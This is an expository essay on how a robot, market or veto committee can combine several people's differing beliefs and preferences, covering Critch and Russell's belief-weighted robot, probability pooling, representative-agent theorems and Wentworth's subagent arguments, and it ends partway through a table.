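Two people who make a bet also agree to it because their beliefs differ, and most people see nothing wrong with that. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies what happens when one machine serves several people with different beliefs, and its main example is a bet of this kind.

Ann and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what color the cake is. Ann is 90% sure it will be red and 10% sure it will be green, and Bob's probabilities are reversed. The robot will see the cake before dividing it.

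An even split is worth 20 to each of them. But suppose they tell the robot to give Ann the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

so both prefer this bet to an even split.

A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out the bet. Let Ann's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving all of it to Ann scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving all of it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The color appears in none of these scores, so the choice depends only on r:

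| Ann's weight | What the robot does | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Splits it or gives it all to Bob | At most 20 | At least 20 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits it | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Splits it or gives it all to Ann | At least 20 | At most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Ann the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

At a weight of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could let the color break the tie, but one of the two would still expect no more than 20. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet does.

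The robot can carry out the bet if its weights change with what it sees. Under Critch and Russell's rule, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the observation:

Ann's new weight : Bob's new weight = w × P_Ann(observation) : v × P_Bob(observation)

If the weights start at 1:1 and the cake is red, they become 0.9:0.1, or 9:1. Ann now has 90% of the total weight, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. If the cake is green, the weights become 1:9 and Bob gets it.

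Any ratio of starting weights between 2:9 and 9:2 leads to the same bet. The disagreement has to be large enough, though. If each person were only 60% sure of their color, a red cake would change equal weights to 3:2, and the robot would split it. Ann and Bob would prefer the split, because the bet would be worth only 18 to each.

Critch and Russell proved that this holds generally. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan is better for one person without being worse for another. They showed that a plan is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, it maximizes the weighted sum of expected utilities at every step. Here, each person's expected utility is estimated using their own beliefs, and the weights change as described above. If everyone has the same beliefs, every observation multiplies all the weights by the same number, so their ratios never change and the rule reduces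 to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

Small differences in belief can have large effects over time. Suppose the robot makes ten independent observations, and Ann had given each result a probability of 60% and Bob 40%. The ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's would go from 1:1 to about 58:1, and Bob would have little influence on what the robot did next.

The result assumes that Ann and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. It also assumes that they keep to the plan, although whoever loses the bet has a reason to back out. Contracts in general face this problem.

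People who must agree to share a machine have a reason to insist on such a plan. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two countries that could build a powerful AI system together or race to build their own. Fixed weights can leave both countries expecting less from the joint system than they could have, which makes a race more attractive.

### The robot is still coherent

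Critch and Russell also proved that every Pareto-optimal plan is the best plan for a single agent with a suitable model of the world, so a robot whose weights change can still have coherent preferences. In the cake example, this agent believes that a hidden coin toss has decided which of two worlds it is in. In one world, Ann's probabilities are correct and only her utility counts, and in the other, the same is true for Bob.

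The agent first gives each world a probability of 50%. When it sees a red cake, it updates by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, and becomes 90% sure that it is in Ann's world. Giving Ann the cake then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob. The shifting weights are the agent's changing probabilities of being in each world.

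The robot is therefore an expected-utility maximizer, so it is coherent and nobody can use it as a money pump. It violates only Savage's further requirement that an outcome's value not depend on unrelated facts. Neither Ann nor Bob cares about the cake's color, but the robot values giving Ann the cake at 27 if it is red and at 3 if it is green.

Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* considers his impossibility theorem without this requirement. If the value of an outcome can depend on the facts in any way, the impossibility disappears, but an agent's beliefs can no longer be inferred from its choices. The robot's choices fit a 50% probability that the cake is red, with giving it to Ann worth 27 if it is red and 3 if it isn't. They fit a 90% probability equally well if giving it to Ann is worth 15 whatever the color and the values of the other outcomes change to match, since 0.9 ×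 15 = 0.5 × 27 and 0.1 × 15 = 0.5 × 3. When Mongin added enough structure to determine the probabilities again, versions of the impossibility returned, though under stronger assumptions.

A disagreement about facts can thus leave a group coherent but with beliefs and values that can't be told apart. Respecting every unanimous preference also has a practical drawback. A similar robot managing the duel would expect 0.7 from fighting in Felix's world and 0.7 in Oskar's, so it would send both men out to fight.

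The cake bet has the same structure as the duel. For any single probability of a red cake, Ann's and Bob's expected utilities from the bet total 30, compared with 40 for an even split. Whether their agreement should count seems to depend on who is deciding. Ann and Bob won't willingly share a robot that they both expect to serve them worse than it could. Someone deciding on their behalf has less reason to act on two beliefs that contradict each other.

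### Respecting only agreements based on shared beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues propose a weaker Pareto condition. It applies only to options for which the members agree on the probability of each possible result. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too.

They proved that the group meets this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probability function is a weighted sum of their probability functions, with the probability weights adding up to 1. The utility result is Harsanyi's theorem, but the probability result is more surprising because the condition doesn't specify how to combine conflicting beliefs.

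Suppose every member considers an event 50% likely, and the group prefers one of two outcomes to the other. Every member is indifferent between a bet that gives the first outcome if the event happens and the second if it doesn't, and a bet that swaps the outcomes. The group must also be indifferent, so it has to give the event a probability of 50%. Gilboa and colleagues extend this reasoning to other events.

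With equal weights, such a group calls off the duel and splits the cake. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the condition alone doesn't rule out negative weights or dictators.

But members can also share a belief for conflicting reasons. Mongin gives an example with an urn of many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 10% are white. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. A third person wants to know whether they drew an even number of white balls in total (zero or two).

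If Ann drew a white ball, she thinks the number can be even only if Bob drew one too, so she gives an even number a probability of 10%. If Bob also drew a white ball, he gives the same answer, and the average is 10%. But someone who knows how the draws work can infer from the two answers that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. Gilboa and colleagues' condition would still apply, because Ann and Bob agree on the probability. Mongin notes that if they heard each other's answers, both would change their minds, and the group could then safely follow their new probabilities.

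*Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) makes the more basic objection that there is no reason for one theorem to settle both what a group should believe, which is a question about evidence, and how it should weigh its members' interests, which is an ethical question. A group might do better to take its probabilities from the best available evidence and use its members' preferences only to decide what to value.

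### Learning before or after pooling

Averaging probabilities also causes trouble when members learn something new. Dietrich (2021) illustrates this in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* with a different version of the duel. In it, Felix and Oskar both value winning at 1, but Felix values losing at −5 and Oskar values it at 0. Felix wins if he is stronger. Oskar wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon.

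| | Felix is stronger | Oskar is stronger | Oskar has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felix's probabilities | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Oskar's probabilities | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Average | 50% | 10% | 40% |

The average utility is 0.5 if Felix wins and −2 if Oskar wins. A group that averages both utilities and probabilities expects a utility of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.75 from a duel, so it opposes one.

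Both men then learn that Oskar does not have a better weapon. If the group updates its own probabilities, Felix's chance of winning becomes 50/60, or about 83%. The duel is now worth about 0.08, so the group favors it. If the two men update first and the group then averages their new probabilities of 94% and 50%, Felix's chance is 72%. The duel is then worth about −0.19, so the group still opposes it. A group whose beliefs depend on the order of these steps can't reliably carry out its plans, and it may accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money.

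Dietrich's solution is to keep adding up utilities but to combine probabilities geometrically, a method also known as logarithmic pooling. The group's probability for each possible state of the world is proportional to

P₁(state)^b₁ × P₂(state)^b₂ × … × Pₙ(state)^bₙ

where the exponents b₁ to bₙ are the members' weights, which are not negative and add up to 1. With equal weights, Felix's chance of winning becomes 80% whether the group pools before or after the news. Ruling out a state leaves the ratios between the others unchanged, and under this rule the group's ratio between two states depends only on the members' ratios between the same two.

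Dietrich proved that, when there are three or more states and members' utilities stay fixed, this is the only kind of rule that meets three conditions. The group must update by Bayes's rule when its members learn something, its preferences must change continuously with theirs, and it must respect unanimous indifference when the members agree about every probability. The last condition is much weaker than Gilboa and colleagues'. Ann and Bob have different beliefs about what each of them drew, so the condition doesn't apply to them and the problem with the urn doesn't arise.

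One drawback of geometric pooling is that the result can depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose Ann and Bob each give rain a probability of 50%, so the group does too. If we split rain into light and heavy, Ann might give them 40% and 10%, and Bob 10% and 40%. With equal weights, the group's probability of rain then falls to about 44%, although both members still give it 50%. Averaging doesn't have this problem. Dietrich replies that an ideal agent works with one fixed and complete list of possibilities, and that real people may change their probabilities when they notice finer distinctions.

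Averaging also follows Bayes's rule if the weights change as they did in the cake bet. Felix had thought it 90% likely that Oskar didn't have a better weapon, and Oskar had thought it 30% likely. Multiplying equal weights by these probabilities gives a ratio of 3:1. The group's probability that Felix wins is then 3/4 × 94% + 1/4 × 50%, or 83%, the same as if it had updated its own probabilities. But the group's preferences then depend on what its members used to believe, so two groups whose members now have identical preferences could want different things. Dietrich's framework excludes this, because it makes the group's preferences depend only on its members' current ones.

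Dietrich conjectures that no reasonable rule can meet both his conditions and those of Gilboa and colleagues. Such a rule would have to pool probabilities both geometrically and by averaging, which seems possible only if the group copies one member's beliefs.

### Members who are unsure of the odds

So far, each member has had an exact probability for every event. Suppose instead that each member considers a range of probabilities plausible, and finds one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the range. Ann might put the chance of a red cake between 40% and 90%, and Bob between 10% and 60%. Ann no longer prefers the bet to an even split, because at 40% it is worth only 12 to her. The same goes for Bob.

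In 2016 Eric Danan and colleagues proved that a group of such members can satisfy the ordinary Pareto condition and still give everyone some weight, as long as the members' ranges overlap. The group's range has to lie within the overlap, which here runs from 40% to 60%. If the members have no probability in common, the group has to ignore somebody.

This escape can fail when members consider some probabilities more plausible than others, instead of treating everything within a range alike. Nakamura (2026) proved in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* that the group must then ignore somebody unless at least one probability is most plausible to every member. If the single most plausible probability is 50% to Ann and 51% to Bob, the group can't give weight to both people's preferences, even if each finds the other's number almost as plausible.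 The result also covers some incoherent agents, because Nakamura doesn't require members' preferences to be transitive.

Members who are unsure may also agree that one option is not clearly better than another. In their work on lotteries, Kurata and Nakamura required the group to respect such agreements. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows that the same requirement causes severe problems when probabilities are uncertain, even if all members consider the same range of probabilities plausible.

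In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. In one state of the world, Ann gains 30 and Bob loses 70, and in the other, Bob gains 30 and Ann loses 70. The status quo is worth 0 to both. Both think the state in which Ann gains has a probability between 20% and 80%. If that probability is 80%, Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform, and if it is 20%, Bob does. So neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform, and the group is not allowed to either. But with equal weights, the group should clearly prefer the status quo, because the two lose 40 in total from the reform whichever state occurs.

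The agreement is spurious again, because Ann and Bob rely on different probabilities from the range they share. Kurata and Nakamura proved that a group that adds up utilities and respects all such agreements can give positive weight only to members who share a single exact probability, or to just one member.

They therefore limit the requirement to choices on which the members' utilities agree. Suppose Ann and Bob both gain 30 from the reform in the good state and lose 70 in the bad one, so the reform is at least as good as the status quo only if the good state is at least 70% likely. Ann considers probabilities from 60% to 80% plausible, and Bob those from 20% to 30%. Neither finds the reform at least as good as the status quo, since each considers some probability below 70% plausible. An earlier rule by Danan and colleagues would still let the group adopt 80% as its only probability and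 choose the reform.

Kurata and Nakamura's weaker requirement prevents this. Whenever we pick one plausible probability from each member, the group must have a probability that is a weighted average of those picked. If we pick 60% from Ann and 30% from Bob, the group needs a probability between 30% and 60%. In this example, 50% alone would be enough, because it lies between Ann's probability and Bob's whichever ones we pick.

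The group has less freedom when the members' ranges overlap. If both consider 40% plausible, we can pick 40% from each. The only average of 40% and 40% is 40%, so the group must consider it plausible too. If the members share a whole range of probabilities, the group must consider all of it plausible, and may have to leave options unranked even when its members want exactly the same things.

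## Markets and veto committees leave some options unranked

A market combines people's preferences through the trades they accept or refuse, without votes, sums of utility or pooled beliefs. In 2019 the AI researcher John Wentworth used markets to challenge the common inference that a system nobody can exploit must be maximizing some utility function. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he later summarized his argument that a market of utility-maximizing traders cannot be exploited, yet does not itself maximize a utility function because its preferences are incomplete.

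We have to infer a market's preferences from its trades. Suppose an outsider offers the market a deal. The market accepts if the traders can divide the result among themselves so that at least one of them gains and nobody loses, and it refuses otherwise.

### One offer, two answers

The following example adapts one from *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Their utilities for p peppers and m mushrooms are:

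Alice: p^(2/3) × m^(1/3)

Bob: p^(1/3) × m^(2/3)

Alice and Bob both want some peppers and some mushrooms, but Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. Together they hold 100 of each.

If Alice owns everything, one more mushroom is worth about half a pepper to her. When an outsider offers her one mushroom for one pepper, she refuses, because the trade would lower her utility from 100 to about 99.7. If Bob owns everything, one more mushroom is worth about two peppers to him. He accepts the same offer, because it would raise his utility from 100 to about 100.3.

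No utility function over the market's total goods can fit both cases, because it would have to rank 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms above 99 peppers and 101 mushrooms in the first case and below them in the second.

When both of them own something, the price is in between. Alice puts two-thirds of her wealth into peppers and Bob puts in one-third of his. If Alice's share of the wealth is a, together they put (1 + a)/3 of it into peppers and (2 − a)/3 into mushrooms. Because there are equal numbers of each, a mushroom is worth (2 − a)/(1 + a) peppers. If Alice and Bob have equal wealth, a mushroom is worth one pepper.

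Someone who knows only the totals can therefore predict some of the trades the market will accept. It will buy a mushroom for much less than half a pepper and sell one for much more than two peppers. Between those prices, whether it trades can depend on who owns what.

### Why nobody can pump money out of the market

A market that changes its answers like this looks easy to exploit. Suppose Bob owns everything and buys a mushroom from an outsider for 1.5 peppers. All of his goods then pass to Alice, who sells a mushroom back for 0.6 peppers. The market has 100 mushrooms again but 0.9 fewer peppers. An outsider who could keep moving the goods between Alice and Bob could repeat these trades.

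But Bob would never agree to give Alice everything, so this money pump requires a theft or a tax. Voluntary trades can't produce the same loss. Suppose Alice and Bob have already made every trade with each other that would help one without hurting the other. They then accept a series of outside deals, none of which leaves either worse off, and end up with fewer peppers and no more mushrooms than they started with. They could instead have divided their original goods to match that final division and given Alice the leftover peppers. She would have gained and Bob would not have lost, which contradicts the assumption that no such trade remained.

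The assumption matters because if Alice held only mushrooms and Bob only peppers, a middleman could arrange a swap and keep some of the goods as a fee. Both would be better off, but the market would have less in total.

### Wealth is a hidden state

Wentworth describes the distribution of wealth as a hidden state because it affects the market's choices but doesn't appear in the prices or the total holdings. Trading changes this distribution, so the market's choices can be path-dependent, meaning that they depend on how the market reached its present state.

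For example, suppose Alice and Bob each start with goods worth 108 peppers, and they can trade at prices set by a much larger outside market. Whenever the price changes, they both trade until they have their favorite mix. They don't anticipate further changes. The price of a mushroom starts and ends at one pepper, but it can take two routes:

| Price of a mushroom, in peppers | Alice's final wealth | Bob's final wealth | Final total holdings |
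|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2, then 4, then 1 | 144 | 150 | 146 peppers, 148 mushrooms |
| 1, then 4, then 2, then 1 | 150 | 144 | 148 peppers, 146 mushrooms |

The final prices and the total wealth of 294 are the same both times, but the market holds different goods. A single utility maximizer with the same wealth and prices would choose the same goods both times, unless it was indifferent between the two bundles.

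Sometimes the market's preferences don't determine how its wealth will change. If an outsider gives the market ten mushrooms, Alice could take them all, Bob could take them all, or they could share. In each case at least one person gains and nobody loses. In practice the rules of trading usually narrow the possible outcomes, for instance by giving everyone the same price.

The market also never directly chooses the distribution of wealth. If Alice owns everything, she won't agree to a swap that gives it all to Bob. If Bob owns everything, he won't agree to the reverse. Adding ten peppers to either distribution changes neither refusal, so the two distributions are unranked, not tied. The market's preferences over who owns what are transitive but incomplete. The market follows the strong Pareto rule from Weymark's work on oligarchies, with every trader holding a veto.

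Wentworth's argument therefore involves two kinds of options. The market has no fixed ranking of total goods, because its choices between them depend on who owns what. It does have a fixed ranking of full descriptions of who owns what, but that ranking omits some pairs. A utility function would rank every pair, so none matches the market's choices over either kind of option.

### When a market behaves like one buyer

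Economists have long asked when they can treat a whole market as a representative agent, a single imagined utility maximizer whose choices match the market's. In 1953 the economist Terence Gorman worked out when demand depends only on prices and total income, however people divide that income:

D(prices, y₁ + … + yₙ) = D₁(prices, y₁) + … + Dₙ(prices, yₙ)

Here yᵢ is person i's income and Dᵢ is what that person buys. The equation holds for every division of income only if an extra dollar goes to the same purchases no matter who receives it. People can still differ in what they buy first. One household might need more heating than another, but both must split any further money in the same way.

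Alice and Bob fail this test. Moving a dollar from Alice to Bob reduces spending on peppers by about 33 cents.

Gorman's condition bears on Wentworth's claim. If one utility function over total goods described a market under every division of wealth, the market's purchases would depend only on prices and total income, so the traders would have to meet Gorman's condition. Most groups of people don't, because rich and poor households spend extra money differently.

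Holding the division of income fixed makes things much easier. Eisenberg (1958), in *Aggregation of Utility Functions*, proved that a market then has a utility function of its own if each person's utility is continuous and concave, and doubles whenever their goods double. Alice's and Bob's utilities meet these conditions. To find the market's utility for a stock of goods, raise each person's utility to the power of their income share, multiply the results, and divide the goods so that the product is as large as possible. For Alice and Bob this gives, up to a constant,

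p^((1+a)/3) × m^((2−a)/3)

where a is Alice's share of income. With equal incomes, the two of them together act like one buyer who cares equally about peppers and mushrooms. This market would be coherent if Alice's share never changed. It has no single utility function because her share can change.

Other economists have defined a representative agent more loosely or more strictly. *Community Preferences and the Representative Consumer* (Muellbauer, 1976) lets the representative's income depend on how total income is distributed, which allows differences in taste and spending patterns that Gorman's condition excludes. But the distribution of income still affects what the market buys.

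By contrast, Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, require the representative's utility for the average allocation to equal a weighted average of people's utilities for their own allocations. They also require the representative's utility to come from the same family as everyone else's. They proved that this works only if each person's utility is

V(x; a) = c · x + h(a)

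where x lists the person's goods, a now stands for whatever distinguishes that person from others, and c gives each good a fixed value that is the same for everyone. People can then differ only by a constant, which never affects a choice. The result rules out most utility functions that economists use, including any with diminishing returns. However, a market can fail this test and still act like one buyer, as Alice and Bob do when their incomes are fixed.

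### Fixed ownership doesn't guarantee consistent choices

In real markets, incomes change with prices even if nobody gives anything away, because people earn money by selling what they own. Suppose Ines owns 100 mushrooms and wants two mushrooms with every pepper, while Jonas owns 100 peppers and wants two peppers with every mushroom. They can buy and sell at whatever price outsiders set:

| Price of a mushroom | Ines ends up with | Jonas ends up with | Total |
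|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pepper | 33⅓ peppers, 66⅔ mushrooms | 66⅔ peppers, 33⅓ mushrooms | 100 peppers, 100 mushrooms |
| 2 peppers | 40 peppers, 80 mushrooms | 50 peppers, 25 mushrooms | 90 peppers, 105 mushrooms |

At the lower price, Ines and Jonas choose a total of 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, worth 200 peppers. They could have had 90 peppers and 105 mushrooms for 195 peppers. At the higher price, they choose 90 peppers and 105 mushrooms, though they could have kept 100 of each. No single buyer who always wants more of both goods could make these two choices while maximizing a utility function. The choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who picks X when Y is available never picks Y when X is available.

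Ines and Jonas are each consistent. A higher mushroom price makes Ines richer and Jonas poorer, and Ines spends much of her extra wealth on mushrooms. Together, they therefore want more mushrooms when mushrooms cost more.

In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how little the consistency of individuals implies about a market. Their results concern excess demand, the amount of each good that traders want to hold minus the amount they own. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that the market's excess demand inherits just three properties from its traders:

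- It changes continuously with prices.
- The total value of what traders want to buy equals the total value of what they want to sell.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that for any function with these three properties, some set of traders with ordinary, consistent preferences produces it at all prices above a minimum that can be as small as we like. The weak axiom is not among the three properties, so a market can violate it.

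Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that this result holds even when all traders have the same preferences and almost the same income. It fails only when their incomes are exactly equal. Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont found conditions under which a wide spread of incomes or tastes makes a market's total demand better behaved than its members' demands.

These theorems show what can happen in some market, but not how often it happens. If we can see individual incomes, we can test whether a market's behavior is consistent with utility maximization by its members. Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, derived inequalities that prices, individual incomes and total goods must satisfy if they come from a market of utility maximizers.

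### A representative who disagrees with everyone

Kirman argued that economists can go wrong by treating a market as one buyer, even when it acts like one. A tax, for example, can change which single buyer the market acts like. Suppose a tax moves income from Alice to Bob, cutting her share from a half to a quarter. The price of a mushroom rises from 1 pepper to 1.4. An economist who still modeled the market as the pre-tax buyer would predict no change in price, because the total goods are the same.

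The representative can also rank two situations the opposite way from everyone it represents. In 1984 Michael Jerison constructed an example with two people who each receive a fixed share of total income. Their combined purchases match those of one utility maximizer, but this representative prefers one situation to another when both people prefer the other. A market can therefore be coherent in its purchases and still violate the Pareto condition.

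This can't happen under Eisenberg's assumptions, because the market's utility is then a product of its members' utilities and rises whenever all of theirs do. Fixed income shares alone don't guarantee this.

Representative agents also make theories harder to test. If the data contradict a model with one representative consumer, the theory of how people save might be wrong, or it might be wrong to treat millions of people as one. In Kirman's example, total US consumption varied less than a standard theory of saving predicted for a single consumer. A model in which people of different ages each followed that theory reproduced the pattern. Kirman concluded that economists should stop using representative agents.

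### How much of the market argument has a proof

Wentworth described his claim as the "nonexistence of a representative agent," a phrase from economics. The AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd and another reader searched the economics literature for a supporting theorem that assumed only that a market is coherent and derived what its traders must be like. They found nothing general enough. They thought the work of Gorman and of Jackson and Yariv assumed too much about the form of the representative's utility function. Someone also offered a bounty for a suitable paper, without success.

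The other reader later suggested that economists mean something different by the phrase. An economist usually wants a representative whose preferences resemble a typical person's, while Wentworth was asking whether the market has any complete ranking.

Parts of his claim still have solid proofs. The Alice and Bob example shows that a market of coherent traders can lack a utility function over total goods. Gorman's condition shows that markets normally lack one when traders take prices as given and the function has to work for every division of wealth. A short, general proof also shows that voluntary trades can't drain an efficient market.

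The missing theorem would have to cover the divisions of wealth that a particular market can reach. Alice and Bob's market is coherent if their shares of income never change, but incoherent if those shares can change enough. A general theorem would also have to cover uncertain outcomes and traders large enough to influence prices.

### A committee that orders pizza

Wentworth extends the argument from markets to veto committees, groups that change their state only if no member objects. In his example, two people share a pizza. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni:

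| Pizza | Pepperoni lover's utility | Mushroom lover's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The committee will swap a plain pizza for any of the others, and either single-topping pizza for one with both toppings. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. If it starts with a plain pizza and someone offers a single topping, it takes whichever one comes first and keeps it until someone offers both.

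A money pump can't work on this committee. Each swap the committee makes raises at least one member's utility and lowers nobody's, so no series of swaps can bring it back to where it started.

The committee's preferences don't always determine its choice, though. If it has a plain pizza and can switch to pepperoni or mushroom, both are improvements, but it prefers neither to the other. Wentworth replied to this objection that the choice depends on the committee's internal workings, which its preferences don't describe.

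### Every finite ranking without cycles fits some committee

Wentworth also argued for the converse. If an agent chooses among finitely many options and its preferences contain no cycles, we can describe it as a committee of utility maximizers with vetoes. Under his definition, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, so its preferences are transitive.

The committee has one member for each complete ranking that agrees with all the agent's preferences and fills in the gaps. If the agent prefers A to B, every member does too, so the committee accepts a swap of B for A. If the agent leaves A and B unranked, at least one member ranks A above B and at least one ranks B above A, because adding either preference to the agent's existing ones creates no cycle. The committee then refuses to swap in either direction, as the agent does.

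The four pizzas have two such rankings. Both put the two-topping pizza first and the plain one last, and they differ only on whether pepperoni ranks above mushroom. A committee of two is therefore enough, and one member would be too few because that member would have to rank pepperoni against mushroom.

In mathematics, the order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of rankings needed to represent them. The name comes from drawing each option as a point, with one axis for each member's ranking. One option is better than another if it is higher on every axis. An agent with a complete ranking needs one axis, and the pizza committee needs two.

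Some preferences need many more. Suppose a buyer is looking at ten old houses, each with a renovation plan. She prefers each renovated house to any of the other nine old houses. But each renovation would remove what she likes most about that house, so she can't rank a house against its own renovation. She also leaves the old houses unranked among themselves, and the renovated ones too.

A committee with her preferences needs ten members. For each house, some member must prefer the old version to the renovated one, and no member can do this for two houses. A member who did would have cyclic preferences: old house 1 over renovated house 1, renovated house 1 over old house 2, old house 2 over renovated house 2, and renovated house 2 over old house 1.

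Here the committee is half as large as the list of options, which could be a problem for agents with preferences over whole states of the world. Twenty on-off switches have about a million possible states, so a committee half that size would have more than 500,000 members. One reader raised this worry about Wentworth's proposal. Another replied that human preferences are far from random and probably need many fewer members, because people care about a limited number of things and small changes in the world usually matter little to them.

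The construction covers only options without uncertainty. For lotteries with known chances, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a similar result in 2004. If an agent meets a suitable continuity condition and the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions except completeness, a set of utility functions can represent its preferences, as in Kurata and Nakamura's work on lotteries. Each function then corresponds to a committee member with a veto. Wentworth conjectured that something similar holds for agents with their own beliefs about uncertain events, but did not prove it.

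### Whether the members exist

Wentworth suggested that human behavior may resemble the choices of a committee, and that this could give a theoretical basis to the idea that the mind contains several competing agents. The construction alone can't show that the mind contains them. A single person who follows the rule "keep the topping I have unless I can get both" makes the same choices as the pizza committee. Similarly, the house buyer may have one general dislike of renovations that destroy a building's character, rather than ten inner agents who each defend a house.

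Different committees can also produce identical behavior. Suppose an agent never swaps any of three options, A, B and C, for another. Its choices fit a committee of two with the rankings ABC and CBA. They also fit Ines, Jonas and Kim, with their rankings of ABC, BCA and CAB, if each has a veto. We can't tell from the agent's choices which committee it contains, or whether it contains one at all.

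Having real members doesn't guarantee this kind of behavior either. When Ines, Jonas and Kim decide by majority vote, a trader can lead them through a series of trades back to where they started, but when each of them has a veto, they refuse every trade. A reader pointed out that Wentworth's argument depended entirely on requiring unanimity, and Wentworth agreed that it mostly did.

One commenter worried that if every system fits some committee, the description rules nothing out. Wentworth answered that forbidding cycles is a serious restriction, because many possible systems would give up resources to go in circles. But the strength of the restriction depends on how we define a state. To handle path dependence, Wentworth splits one visible state into several. For example, someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia.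 Wentworth treats New York as two different states for that person.

If we treated every difference in history as a difference in state, no agent could return to an earlier state. Even the candidate in the dean's office, who paid $60 to get back to the contract she started with, would have no cycle in her preferences. We therefore have to decide what counts as part of the state before we look at the choices. Wealth is a good variable to include in a market because we can measure it separately, and the traders never vote to redistribute it. Nobody has identified a comparable variable for a human mind.

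Wentworth also offered an evolutionary argument. If a system consists of agents with vetoes, small changes to those agents still leave a system that doesn't spend resources only to end up where it started. Small changes to other kinds of system are more likely to introduce such waste. He therefore expected evolution to produce committee-like behavior mostly through actual committees of agents. He called this a conjecture. Testing it would mean looking for separate agents inside a brain or a trained neural network.

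Whether the members are real also matters because real members can make deals. The pepperoni lover, for example, might give up a veto in exchange for something else. Nate Soares later objected that a committee that never makes such deals passes up gains, and Wentworth accepted this objection in 2023.

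## Whether contracts turn the group into a single maximizer

A veto committee turns down any change that hurts one of its members, even if the others could compensate that member and still come out ahead. Soares objected that capable agents would not pass up such gains. He made the case in a dialogue based on real conversations with Wentworth, in which Alice and Bob's market receives two offers:

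| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | Loses 1 pepper | Gains 2 mushrooms |
| Second offer | Gains 3 peppers | Loses 2 mushrooms |
| Both offers | Gains 2 peppers | No change |
| Both offers, then Alice gives Bob a pepper | Gains 1 pepper | Gains 1 pepper |

Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would be better off by one pepper.

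The market doesn't expose itself to a money pump by refusing the offers, because it keeps everything it had. Wentworth originally argued that a market can avoid sure losses without having a utility function. Soares replied that a market whose traders also collect every sure gain will behave much more like a single agent.

Side payments aren't always necessary. Suppose Alice and Bob can't pay each other, and they will get an offer in which one gains $1,000,000 and the other loses $1, with a coin toss deciding who gains. If both keep their vetoes, whoever would lose $1 will veto the offer, and they get nothing. If they agree before the toss to accept either result, each gains about $500,000 on average. After the toss, the loser could save $1 by backing out, but Soares expects sufficiently smart agents to keep the agreement anyway.

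Wentworth accepted much of this but pointed out that many real systems can't make side deals. The pancreas and the thalamus, for example, both draw on the body's energy supply but can't agree to trade it on better terms. Whether a group becomes a single maximizer therefore depends on which agreements its members can make and keep.

### A contract about pizza

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members of a veto committee have a reason to sign a contract that completes the committee's preferences. This reversed Wentworth's earlier view that groups face no strong pressure to do so. Their example has two people with these utilities:

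| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Both committee members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. The committee therefore ranks pepperoni above mushroom but doesn't rank anchovy against either. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness. The person who could not rank either legal career against music had the same pattern of preferences.

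Suppose the committee has a mushroom pizza. Someone will offer to swap it for anchovy, and then to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, so the committee keeps the mushroom pizza, although both members would rather have pepperoni. They could agree to accept both swaps, but if the second offer might never come, John risks ending up with anchovy.

Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to accept some swaps at random. Suppose the committee will start with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 30%. It will then get one offer, which is anchovy if it has mushroom and pepperoni if it has anchovy. With vetoes, it refuses every time. Under the contract, it accepts anchovy for mushroom one-third of the time and pepperoni for anchovy one-quarter of the time. Each rule moves 10 percentage points of probability, so the final chance of anchovy is still 40%:

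| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 30% | 40% | 30% | 2.1 | 1.9 |
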